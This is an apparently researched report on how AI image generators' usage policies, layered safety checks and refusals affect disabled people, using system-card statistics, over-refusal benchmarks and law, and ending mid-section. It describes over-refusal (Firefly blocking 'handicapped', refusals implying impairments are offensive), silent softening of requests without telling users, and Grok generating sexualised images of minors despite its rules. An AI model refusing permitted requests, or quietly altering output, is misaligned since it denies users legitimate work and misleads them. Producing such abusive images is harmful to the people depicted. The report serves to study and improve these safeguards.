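People who use an image service agree to its written rules, and the company can suspend anyone who breaks them. The rules also affect people who never read them, because safety systems check requests against the company's policies. If a policy doesn't mention disability, these systems can flag mockery of disabled people only under a broader rule.

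### Which companies name disability

Adobe, Microsoft and Meta include disability in their rules against hate. Adobe (2026) bars content that "attacks or dehumanizes a group" on the basis of "serious disease or disability", among other traits. Microsoft's *Policies* prohibit attacks and insults based on disability status, whether a user or a generative AI application created the content. Meta's *Hateful conduct* lists both disability and serious disease, but it applies to posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

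The other four companies don't name disability. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban harassment and "hate-based violence" without listing any protected characteristics. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans hate speech and doesn't list any either. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* refer to a "legally protected characteristic", which includes disability in many countries. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* exclude images that people might view as "in some way derogatory to a community". xAI, which now publishes its rules for Grok under the name SpaceXSI (2026), has no rule about hate and asks users to "be a good human".

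Google's *Content and Abuse Program Policy*, which covers its forum for AI developers, explicitly mentions disability. Its rule against insulting disabled people on that forum is therefore more specific than the rule that applies to insulting pictures made with Gemini.

A rule that names disability isn't always enforced. Meta's *Comment targeting people with Down syndrome* (2025) describes how the company initially left up a Facebook comment that called people on the spectrum "a different species of human" and ridiculed a girl the user knew, and removed it only after the Oversight Board raised the case. Still, a list that names disability probably helps a language model apply the rules, because the model doesn't have to work out whether people who stutter are "a community".

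The table compares the companies' main rules. Microsoft's row includes its policy for the generator Image Creator and its terms (Microsoft, 2025) for the chatbot Copilot. Meta's row includes its terms (Meta, 2025) for people who supply photos to get AI images of themselves.

| Company | Names disability | Demeaning images | Images of real people | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Bans harassment, and shaming minors for their appearance | No use of a likeness without consent if it could pass as authentic | No non-consensual intimate content |
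| Google | No | Bans hate speech, bullying and insults | No undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | No pornography |
| SpaceXSI | No | Bans defamatory or false portrayals of a person | No deceptive impersonation | No undressing of real people, no pornographic likenesses |
| Midjourney | No | Bans disrespectful or derogatory images | No images that could be used to harass or defame | No nudity, sexualised images or fetishes |
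| Adobe | Yes | Bans attacks on a group | No impersonation or privacy violations | No pornography or explicit nudity |
| Microsoft | Yes | Bans harmful stereotypes and demeaning images | No edits without permission | No adult content |
| Meta | Yes | Bans direct attacks on people | Photos for AI images of yourself must match live ones | Separate rules |

### Jokes, photographs and sex

The classmates who want to edit a boy into a wheelchair would break several of these rules, though not necessarily every company's rule about hate. Adobe's hate rule protects groups, so a picture that ridicules one boy might not violate it. Microsoft's policy for Image Creator fits better because it also bars "degrading or demeaning images" of individuals. OpenAI's general ban on harassment and its ban on "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing" a minor's appearance fit too.

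SpaceXSI prohibits portraying a person "in a false light", which would cover the fake video of Zhang Haidi standing up from her wheelchair. That rule can't apply to an invented person, so a picture that mocks an invented disabled man would break only SpaceXSI's general ban on harmful or abusive activities. A user could easily argue that a joke isn't harmful or abusive.

Microsoft's Copilot terms ban exploiting others "based on age, disability, or social or economic situations". A fuller version of the rule, in Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers, covers taking advantage of a person's vulnerability to distort that person's behaviour. It protects disabled people from manipulation and has little to do with how pictures show them, although the shorter wording sounds like a rule against the fake shopkeepers with Down syndrome.

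Companies differ most on when a user may edit a photo of someone else. The Copilot terms require the person's permission for any edit, so the classmates would break them even if the picture were flattering. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) similarly required explicit consent. OpenAI's current usage policies require consent only where the result could "confuse authenticity". An obvious cartoon of the boy in a wheelchair might comply with that clause, though it would still be harassment.

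A service that receives a photo usually has no evidence of whether the person in it agreed. Meta partly solves this when users supply photos to improve AI images of themselves. Its software compares those photos with live ones the user took during setup. A similar check could let a woman edit her own swimwear photo while blocking the same edit to a stranger's. The developer would need to test the check on people with facial differences, because it might fail to recognise them.

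Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Midjourney ban pornography for everyone, so on paper they treat disabled adults the same as others. SpaceXSI's restrictions concern children and the likenesses of real people, and leave more room for sexual pictures of invented adults. Midjourney also bans "fetishes", and Microsoft's code for business customers bans "fetish content", but neither company defines the term. A reviewer could apply the ban only to erotic close-ups of a residual limb, or to any picture of an amputee in a bikini.

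An older version of Midjourney's rules listed "deformed bodies" as an example of gore, between violence and severed limbs. Someone with a limb difference could have read this as a ban on pictures of her body. The current version replaces the phrase with "mutilated bodies", which is much better because it refers to an injury. The rules still list "severed limbs", which a moderation check could wrongly apply to a healed residual limb.

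Even a clear rule can fail. xAI's rules already prohibited sexualising children and depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Grok made sexualised images of minors at the start of 2026, apparently breaking the first of these rules. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that two weeks later, xAI said it had added technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. SpaceXSI's current rules explicitly name "undressing or nudifying real persons", but the technical block probably did more to stop the images than any change of wording could.

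### No duty to draw people accurately

None of these rules requires an accurate picture of a disabled person. They mostly regulate users, and a user who asks for a portrait of someone with one arm and gets someone with two hasn't broken any rule. Adobe warns that results may be inaccurate and asks users to judge for themselves. Google's guidelines for Gemini rule out some factual errors, but only those that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, which would be unlikely to include a braille display drawn as a sheet of paper.

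Microsoft's ban on "promoting harmful stereotypes" is more promising because it also covers AI-generated content. Read literally, it could apply to a generator that puts blindfolds on blind people, but it is part of a rule against content that attacks, insults or degrades someone. A cheerful picture of a wheelchair user does none of those things, even if the generator repeatedly depicts disability that way.

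A duty of accuracy would fit better in rules for the model itself, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists one of the Spec's rules, against hateful content directed at protected groups, but this rule also doesn't require pictures to be accurate.

### How OpenAI checks a request

OpenAI explains how it enforces its rules in the system cards for its models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers two image models, Sunburst and Flare, and describes checks at three points:

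1. Before a request reaches the image model, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it violates them.
2. A separate "safety reasoning model" examines the text and any uploaded pictures that the image tool receives. The system also analyses the two together to detect malicious edits.
3. The safety reasoning model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

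A violation at any point stops the job.

Analysing the text and photo together could help with the classmates' request, but the safety reasoning model can only use what reaches the image tool. If the chat model leaves "so we can laugh at him" out of the prompt, the safety model may not receive the best evidence of the classmates' intent.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, has figures on how much each check contributes. OpenAI gave the earlier model 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and an automatic grader judged 685 of the results to be violations. The check on images caught 87.3% of the 685, the check on prompts caught 77.2%, and together they caught 96.1%. If each check's misses were independent of the other's, the combined rate would be

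1 − (1 − 0.873)(1 − 0.772) ≈ 97.1%

The actual rate is only slightly lower, so the checks mostly miss different pictures. But both checks could miss the same jokes about disability if the written policy doesn't describe such jokes.

### What the 1.09% measures

For Images 2.5, OpenAI again used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. These are some of the results for Sunburst:

| Test prompts | Safe picture generated | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
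|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Other, including compromising depictions of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

Flare showed unsafe pictures for 1.41% of all prompts and Images 2.0 for 1.64%, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between either new model and Images 2.0 on this measure.

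Ordinary users would see unsafe pictures less than 1.09% of the time, because few of them write prompts like these. If one request in 1,000 resembled the test prompts, about one request in 92,000 would lead to an unsafe picture. But someone determined to get an unsafe picture who tried 20 different prompts of this kind would have about a 20% chance of success (1 − 0.9891²⁰), assuming that each attempt was independent.

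The hate figure is also imprecise. OpenAI doesn't give the number of hate prompts, but the published percentages fit two unsafe pictures from about 555 prompts. With so few failures, the true rate for such prompts could plausibly be from about 0.04% to 1.3%.

A "safe" picture may differ from what the user asked for. OpenAI says in the April card that it trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. In that mode, 6.7% of the pictures violated the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. OpenAI doesn't explain how Images 2.5 produced its safe pictures, but the model may have softened many requests in the same way. For example, someone who asked it to ridicule a man's spasms might get a picture of a cheerful man dancing.

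An image generator does little harm when it softens a hateful request, but it could alter a legitimate request in the same way. For example, a comedian with cerebral palsy who asks for a poster of himself spilling drinks over a heckler might get one in which he serves the drinks neatly, with no explanation of the change.

A grader can also mistakenly label an insulting picture as safe. OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may contain errors. A grader could easily miss mockery that depends on context, as in the cartoon of the governor below the steps.

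OpenAI's published results have no separate category for disability and don't show which groups the hate prompts targeted, so a serious weakness could go unnoticed. If 28 of the 555 hate prompts concerned disabled people and both unsafe pictures came from those, the failure rate for disability would be 7%, but OpenAI would still report 0.36% for the hate category. The company could fix this by publishing the number of prompts and failures for each targeted group.

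### What OpenAI reported in 2025

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) also reports how often the company's checks blocked legitimate requests to the first image generator built into GPT-4o. The chat model could refuse a request, and further checks then examined the prompt and the finished picture. OpenAI tested the system with and without the chat model's refusals.

Testers had collected 1,266 examples for violent, abusive or hateful images. On these, the chat model's refusals reduced unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. On a separate set of prompts, meant to reflect real-world use across all categories, over-refusal was only 0.7%. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2026 because the prompts and measures were different. Neither of the 2026 cards includes an over-refusal rate, so readers can't tell whether better blocking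 has also stopped users from getting more legitimate pictures.

OpenAI also acknowledged in 2025 that people might bully someone in ways only the victim would recognise, and that bullying was hard to tell from self-deprecating humour. It chose to allow more in such cases than it had with DALL·E because it had concluded that some earlier refusals implied that ordinary features were offensive, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*.

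At launch, the GPT-4o generator refused to edit realistic photos of children, so it would have stopped the classmates if it had recognised the boy as a child. In a test, the age classifier correctly classified 97% of the photos of children but only 77.6% of the photos of adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. Adults with dwarfism may be especially likely to be mistaken for children and blocked from editing their own photos, but OpenAI didn't report results for them. OpenAI doesn't say in the Images 2.5 card whether the ban still applies.

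The 2025 addendum included tests for bias in gender, race and skin tone, but not disability. The two 2026 cards include no such tests.

### What the law adds

Article 8 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is the closest thing to an international rule about how pictures should show disabled people. It requires governments to combat stereotypes and to encourage "all organs of the media" to portray disabled people in keeping with the convention's purpose. The UK and the EU have joined the convention, while the United States signed it in 2009 but never ratified it. Article 8 gives governments a reason to fund photo libraries or audits, but it doesn't require developers to make their image generators depict prostheses correctly.

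Laws on intimate deepfakes are much more specific. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI-generated one. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A person can be identifiable by a distinguishing feature other than the face, which might include a limb difference. But the Act covers publishing images, not generating them, and applies only to nudity and sexual conduct, so it wouldn't cover most of the free dance videos with altered faces, in which the women wore revealing clothes.

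Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a realistic intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it. An image of a person in underwear can count as intimate.

A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexually explicit deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. In May 2026, EU negotiators also agreed to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, with effect from December. These American, British and European laws protect disabled adults on the same terms as everyone else but don't protect wholly invented adults.

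The AI Act also requires businesses that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. It defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, so it's debatable whether an image of an invented potter with Down syndrome counts. Fraud and consumer law apply to the seller's false claims either way.

Legal protection against hateful content is weaker for disability than for race or religion. The US Constitution protects most hateful speech, whatever group it targets. In England and Wales, the offences of stirring up hatred cover race, religion and sexual orientation but not disability, although Scotland's equivalent includes it. The EU's 2008 framework decision on hate speech also omits disability, but member states can add it, as France has. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect children from abusive content about disability,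 but adults can still see most of it. AI-generated videos of Stephen Hawking losing a wrestling match are probably legal in all these places.

Companies therefore decide for themselves how to treat most mockery, stereotypes and sexual pictures of invented adults, and how often and how accurately to show disabled people. Discrimination law might limit this freedom when a service repeatedly fails or refuses disabled customers. Britain's Equality Act, for example, requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. If a generator kept blocking a woman's portraits because of her residual limb, she could argue that this duty includes fixing the filter, but it's uncertain whether a court would agree.

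## What refusing a request costs

In April 2023, a wheelchair user asked Adobe's image generator Firefly for "the handicapped symbol on a sticker" to put on their own wheelchair. Firefly displayed a message that it had removed one or more words that violated the guidelines. In *Show words omitted from prompt or violates content guidelines* (2023), a thread on Adobe's user forum, an Adobe employee explained that the company had flagged "handicapped" as potentially derogatory. Some disabled people dislike the word, but this user had to use it every day and felt discriminated against. One post read, "We are handicapped, not 5 years old." A second wheelchair user also asked Adobe to allow the word.

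Adobe probably meant the rule to protect disabled people from insults, but it stopped a disabled person from making a sticker and implied that the word they used for themselves was offensive.

### Jang's argument

Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, criticised similar refusals in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written in March 2025 when the company launched image generation in GPT-4o. She wrote that OpenAI's model had previously refused requests such as to "make this person heavier" or make someone's eyes look more Asian. These refusals unintentionally implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive.

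Jang also had broader reasons for refusing less. She thought that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what people may create, and that companies tend to weigh small everyday benefits against worst-case harms. Nobody sees the pictures a service refused to make, so the loss is easy to overlook.

She didn't mention disability, but her argument extends to it as follows:

1. The service refuses a picture because it shows an impairment, and would make the same picture without it.
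2. The user can reasonably conclude that the service finds the impairment offensive.
3. Impairments aren't offensive.
4. Implying that people's bodies are offensive harms them, even if nobody intends it.
5. The refusal doesn't prevent enough harm to justify this, or a narrower rule would prevent as much.

If all five are true, the service shouldn't refuse. Almost everyone would agree that impairments aren't offensive, and the posts on Adobe's forum illustrate the harm, though they are only anecdotes. A test could show whether a service treats the two pictures differently. The serious disagreements are about what a refusal implies and how much harm it prevents.

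### Whose photo it is and what it is for

Jang doesn't say whose photo the user wanted to change. A woman about to have an amputation might upload a photo of herself to see how she would look with a prosthetic leg, and the picture concerns only her. If boys upload a classmate's photo and ask for the same leg, the classmate has an interest in the result, whatever anyone thinks of prostheses.

Under this argument, a service can still refuse some edits of strangers, but its acceptable reasons for refusing are limited. A service that agrees to make a stranger bald, fat or fifty years older but won't put him in a wheelchair is still singling out the wheelchair. A rule that required his consent would apply to all four edits. A developer could plausibly reply that wheelchair edits of strangers are more often meant as cruel jokes than haircut edits are, but a user with an honest reason would still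 see only that the service refused to add a wheelchair.

A refusal can also be about how someone will use the picture. A photographer who turns down work on a leaflet ridiculing wheelchair users doesn't imply that wheelchairs are shameful. This answers Jang only if the refusal depends on the use and the user can tell that it does. Firefly's filter met neither condition, because it reacted to a word without showing the user which one. A message such as "I won't edit this photo to make fun of him" makes clear that the problem is the joke.

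OpenAI created a list that lets public figures opt out of being depicted. One reader asked Jang about people who aren't public figures. An opt-out list can protect only people the system recognises, so it would do little for a schoolboy in an uploaded photo. Jang also wrote that OpenAI had chosen stronger protections for minors, so her argument doesn't support allowing the classmates' request.

### Evidence of over-refusal

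Early image services relied heavily on lists of banned words. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* reported in 2023 that Midjourney blocked "abortion" and medical words such as "cervix", but allowed "liver" and "kidney". Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, said companies restricted prompts because this was cheaper and quicker than fixing their models. He said the restrictions produced "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". Adobe's list also blocked "ominous" and "brutalism", an architectural style, until users complained.

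Automated checks on advertisements have made similar mistakes. *Human Disabilities Baffle Algorithms* reports that Facebook's system regularly rejected ads for clothes designed for disabled people because it mistook the ads for pornography or medical device promotions.

In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) tested 161 prompts about stigmatised people and subjects on five commercial generators. The generators blocked or otherwise restricted 24% of the 805 attempts. Each of the six health prompts, for people with AIDS, leprosy, psoriasis, syphilis, anorexia and Ebola, was restricted by at least one generator, as was "a person with mental health issues". All five accepted "a mafia boss".

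Riccio and colleagues argue that such blocks make people with these conditions less visible, though they acknowledge that pictures of them could also reinforce stigma. They tried each prompt only once per generator, so some results may be due to chance. None of the prompts mentioned a wheelchair, an amputation, blindness or deafness.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones. The researchers started mostly with harmless questions that language models tend to refuse, and had Google's Gemini turn them into requests for pictures. Gemini then removed any that were harmful, and people checked a sample. Finally, the researchers kept only the prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused, which left 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, such as violence, self-harm and discrimination.

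They tested the generators on 1,800 of these and on 1,785 harmful counterparts. In the table, a harmful prompt counts as handled safely if the generator refused it or produced a harmless picture.

| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
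| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

The refusal rates are probably much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to be refused.

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, and describe this as a fundamental trade-off. They seem to have calculated it from separate results for groups of categories. For the five averages in the table, the correlation is

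ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70

where *n* is the number of generators and *d* is the difference between a generator's two ranks. That is still a fairly strong relation, but five generators are too few to establish it.

Although safety and wrongful refusals are correlated, a generator can become safer without wrongly refusing more requests. The developer version of DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than FLUX or Imagen and also handled more harmful ones safely. Cheng and colleagues credit its use of a language model to check prompts. Some filters are also inaccurate. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of the harmful ones.

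Cheng and colleagues group disability with race, religion and other traits in their discrimination category, and they don't report results for disability separately. FLUX refused 34.5% of the harmless prompts in that category, and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 28%.

More recent generators still differ widely in how often they refuse. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the neutral prompts, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. Nano Banana 2 refused 44% of the prompts about race, and it refused a prompt about a bartender taking an order on all three attempts. Only 18 of the 1,831 prompts concerned disability, and the neutral prompts left the trait in question unstated, so these results don't show how either generator treats a request that names an impairment.

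### A paired test for disability

No published audit appears to measure how often image generators refuse requests because they mention disability. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closest, but it studies models that describe pictures rather than generate them. Its evaluators recorded when a model refused and whether disability was the likely reason. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares refusals across gender, religion, sexual orientation and nationality, but not disability.

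Researchers can test whether an image generator refuses requests about some groups more often than others by sending it prompts that differ only in the group they name. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) did this for race and found some evidence that Meta's generator was less likely to refuse sexualised requests about Black girls than about white or Asian girls. Unequal refusals can therefore also leave a group with less protection.

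To test whether an image generator refuses requests because they mention a disability, researchers could compare "a woman waiting for a bus" with "a woman whose left leg ends below the knee waiting for a bus". A third version, "a woman with a large tattoo on her left leg waiting for a bus", would show whether any detail about a leg causes refusals. The test should also include different words for the same impairment, such as "amputee", and requests to edit photos from people who have agreed to take part.

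Testing whether an image generator refuses pictures of disabled children requires comparison pictures of children without disabilities, because the generator may refuse both. Giancarlo_Medeiros5534 (2026), in *Firefly blocking original reference image*, reported that Firefly had rejected the user's own drawing of a smiling child in a wheelchair. Another user replied that Adobe's products wouldn't generate anything involving children. If that's right, the wheelchair didn't cause the rejection. Submitting a drawing of the same child on a bicycle would help to settle the question.

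The analysis depends on the pairs in which the generator refuses only one version. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs it refuses only the version with the impairment 50 times (*b*) and only the other version 10 times (*c*). McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 40²/60 ≈ 26.7

If mentioning the impairment made no difference, only about 5% of tests would give a value above 3.84, so 26.7 is strong evidence that it does. In this example, mentioning it raises the refusal rate by four percentage points.

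When measuring refusals, researchers should also count images that leave out the requested impairment. Otherwise, a generator that never refuses but always leaves out the impairment could get a perfect score. They should also include abusive prompts, because without them a generator with no safeguards would score highest.

### If 50 in 10,000 requests are abusive

Even an accurate filter can block many more legitimate requests than abusive ones. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 requests involving disability and 50 are abusive. Its filter catches 95% of the abusive requests but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It will stop about 48 abusive requests and 498 legitimate ones, so about 91% of the people it blocks will have done nothing wrong. In general, the number of legitimate requests blocked for each abusive one stopped is

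*f*(1 − *a*) / (*ca*)

where *a* is the share of requests that are abusive, *c* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks. The table varies these assumptions.

| Abusive requests in 10,000 | Caught | Wrongly blocked | Abusive requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate per abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 5% | 48 | 498 | 10 |
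| 50 | 95% | 1% | 48 | 100 | 2 |
| 500 | 95% | 5% | 475 | 475 | 1 |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | 5 | 500 | 105 |
| 50 | 99% | 10% | 50 | 995 | 20 |

The stricter filter in the last row stops only two more abusive requests than the one in the first row, but it blocks about 500 more legitimate requests, or roughly 250 for each extra abusive request it stops.

A filter can be justified even if it blocks more legitimate requests than abusive ones. Under the first set of assumptions, it is worth having if an abusive picture does more than about ten times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A sexual picture of a real woman made without her consent clearly does that much harm, but a mild joke about an invented man with a hearing aid may not. A service should therefore filter some kinds of abuse more strictly than others, and any figure for the proper ratio is a moral judgement as well as an estimate.

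Wrongful refusals aren't spread randomly across users, so an average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. If a filter wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate requests at random, someone who made 20 such requests would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one wrongful refusal. But a filter that mistakes a woman's residual limb for a wound may block nearly every portrait she asks for, while most other users never notice a problem. Companies should therefore report how many users are repeatedly refused, along with the overall rate.

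### What a service can do instead

A service that is unsure about a request could ask the user a question. Suppose it asked about all of the roughly 546 requests that the first filter would block. If 90% of the legitimate users answered, the service would recover about 448 legitimate requests. If half of the abusive users gave up or revealed their purpose, the other half would lie and get about 24 abusive pictures. Asking would be better than refusing only if an abusive picture did less than about 19 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Asking would suit doubtful jokes about invented people, but not sexual edits of real people.

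The wording of the question also matters. A woman who has to explain why she wants a prosthesis in her portrait could reasonably feel that the service disapproves of it. Asking "Is this a photo of you?" is better, provided the service asks everyone who requests the same kind of edit.

Sometimes a service can fulfil part of a request instead of refusing it all. It could decline to put the classmate in a wheelchair but offer to draw an invented boy in one. A teacher making a leaflet about accessible schools would lose little, and the picture would no longer show the boy whom other students wanted to mock. *SafeEditor* (2025) explores a related approach, in which a model edits an unsafe picture after generation so that the service doesn't have to block it. This might save some legitimate requests from refusal, but the editor could also mistake a residual limb for an injury and "repair" it, so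 developers would need to test it on pictures of people with limb differences.

When a service refuses a request, it can explain why. Many users in the Adobe thread couldn't tell which word had caused the problem, and one of them had only asked for a sunset. Explanations let users correct misunderstandings and report errors. They could also help abusive users rephrase their requests, which is a reason not to publish a complete list of triggers. But telling the classmates that the service won't ridicule a real person reveals very little about its filters. The explanation also has to be true. If a chatbot has no information about why another check blocked a picture, it should tell the user that, because an invented reason could lead the user to change the wrong thing.

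The worst option is to soften the picture without telling the user. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) define "soft erasure" as an editor returning a picture but ignoring or barely carrying out the requested change. They gave three open editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, and found soft erasure in 3.0%, 6.2% and 21.6% of the results. These rates may be too low, because the automatic judges gave higher scores for following the instructions than human raters did.

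Two of the instructions were to depict a disability. In one example, an editor was told to show an Indian woman as a wheelchair user and returned her portrait almost unchanged. Seo and colleagues don't give separate rates for disability or establish why this happened. Some editors may simply have failed to render the change. The instruction also specified a picture centred on the face, so a faithful close-up might not have shown the wheelchair.

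Users are also left uncertain when a service changes a request without telling them. Tevissen suspected that hidden instructions explained the variety in DALL·E 3's pictures of disabled people, but could not confirm it. Rewriting a prompt to get it past a filter can also change what the user asked for. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote harmless prompts, refusals fell, but the new prompts kept the original meaning only 66% of the time in the sexual content category and 44% in the illegal activities category.

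Softening an image without telling the user avoids an argument with someone who wanted a hateful picture. But a woman who asks for a picture that shows her residual limb, and gets one where a long skirt covers it, may spend an hour rewording her prompt, unaware that a safety rule caused the change. A short note saying that the service had covered the limb would let her object.

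## A rule for deciding, tested on hard cases

An image service that can draw, ask or refuse has to choose within seconds, usually based on a sentence or two and perhaps a photo. It needs a rule, and three are plausible.

Under the caution rule, a service refuses any request that looks sensitive, such as one for a missing limb, a scar, or a real face next to the name of a condition. Supporters can point out that a wrongly refused user may lose only a few minutes, while an image that uses a woman's face without her consent may circulate for years. The rule is also predictable and easy to apply.

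Under the parity rule, a service draws a disabled person whenever it would draw a non-disabled person in the same way. The rule also applies to sexual content. The company doesn't need a theory of disability to follow the rule, and outsiders can check its compliance with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the person is disabled.

The third rule consists of four questions:

1. Consent: does the picture show a real person, and has that person agreed? The service needs agreement before it realistically changes someone else's face or body, whether the user wants to add a wheelchair or a double chin. The user's word may be enough for a harmless edit but not for a sexual one. Satire of public figures needs no consent if viewers can tell that it is satire.
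2. Ridicule or arousal: does the picture make the impairment itself the joke or the source of arousal? The service refuses mockery, and it applies the same sexual limits to a stump as to a foot.
3. Deception: does the user want viewers to believe something false about a real person or event, or to give money to someone who doesn't exist? If so, the service refuses.
4. Defaults: what does the model fill in when the request is vague? The answer is never a reason to refuse, but it affects how the service draws the picture.

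The table applies the three rules to nine requests. The verdicts are judgements, not results from a test of any real generator.

| Request | Caution | Parity | Four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amputee's glamour portrait of herself | Refuse | Draw | Draw, with her arm as it is |
| A wheelchair user's photo of herself without the chair | Refuse | Draw | Draw, after asking what should replace it |
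| A stranger's photo altered to show Down syndrome | Refuse | Draw, if other changes to strangers' faces are allowed | Refuse |
| A politician falsely shown with a walker | Refuse | Draw | Refuse a realistic photo; a cartoon is a closer call |
| A museum's freak-show poster | Refuse | No clear answer | Draw |
| A film villain with a scar | Possibly refuse | Draw | Draw, but don't add scars unasked |
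| A charity appeal | Draw, because it looks harmless | Draw | Draw, but not as an object of pity by default |
| A medical illustration | Refuse | No clear answer | Draw |
| A fake injury photo for an insurance claim | Depends on how gory it looks | Draw | Refuse if the purpose is apparent |

### When users ask for pictures of themselves

Suppose an amputee uploads a snapshot and asks for a glamour portrait of herself with an evening dress, studio lighting and her prosthetic arm. A generator following the parity rule would make the portrait because it would make one for her non-disabled friend, while one following the caution rule would treat her bare shoulders and artificial limb as two reasons to refuse.

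But a generator that accepts a request may still depict the person inaccurately. Amplitude, a magazine for amputees, complains that AI-generated stock images turn amputees into "superhuman cyborgs" and misrepresent what artificial limbs weigh and how they join the body. Parity can fairly be read as requiring accuracy, since a non-disabled woman gets a portrait that looks like her. But a company won't notice that its generator gives an amputee a glowing steel hand if it tests for parity only by counting refusals.

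Under the defaults question, the service has to consider what the word "glamour" should change. It should change the woman's hair and the lighting, but not her arm. Real pictures can help developers here. For Ottobock's campaign, Bebe, who has prosthetic arms, shared footage of herself putting on mascara and getting ready to go out, so that generated pictures of amputees' everyday lives would feel real.

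A wheelchair user who wants the chair taken out of her photo is a harder case for anyone who objects to erasing disability from images. A service meant to keep impairments visible might refuse her, or tell her to be proud of the chair. But people have practical reasons for not showing an impairment. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, includes a man who lost projects after telling clients he was blind. One client ended his contract within days. Another participant had clients who didn't know, and preferred to keep it that way.

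The same person may want to show an impairment in one setting and not in another. For *I Try to Represent Myself as I Am*, Gualano, Jiang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with invisible disabilities, such as dyslexia and chronic conditions, about their avatars in virtual reality. Some used their avatars to raise awareness, some never disclosed a disability, and others decided according to the setting. These participants could conceal their impairments more easily than a wheelchair user can, and earlier research reviewed in the paper found that people with visible disabilities generally wanted avatars that matched their bodies and included their devices. An image generator should therefore include a user's wheelchair by default, but leave it out if the user asks.

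The United Nations' *Disability-Inclusive Communications Guidelines* (2022), written in consultation with an international alliance of disabled people's organisations, advise UN staff to treat a wheelchair as an extension of its owner's personal space and not to move it. By the same principle, only the owner can remove the wheelchair from a picture of herself. Suppose her employer wanted it removed from a team photo because it looked untidy. Under parity, the service would comply, since it would also remove an office chair, but the consent question would prevent this.

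Her request is also vague, because the edited photo could show her sitting on something else or standing. If the editor makes her stand, it has to invent the shape and posture of her legs. It could instead ask whether she wants to be on a sofa or have the photo cropped at the shoulders.

### When the face belongs to someone else

A service that follows the caution rule will rightly refuse to add the features of Down syndrome to a picture of a stranger, but for the wrong reason. It refuses because the request involves the condition, so it will also refuse a father who wants a birthday card showing an invented girl who has Down syndrome, like his daughter.

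Parity gives the worst result in this case. Under parity, a service that lets users make a stranger look older or add freckles has to allow this change too. A consent rule for all such edits would prevent that, but parity doesn't require one. Under the four questions, the service can refuse because nothing suggests that the woman agreed, and it doesn't need to find out whether the user plans to sell nude pictures.

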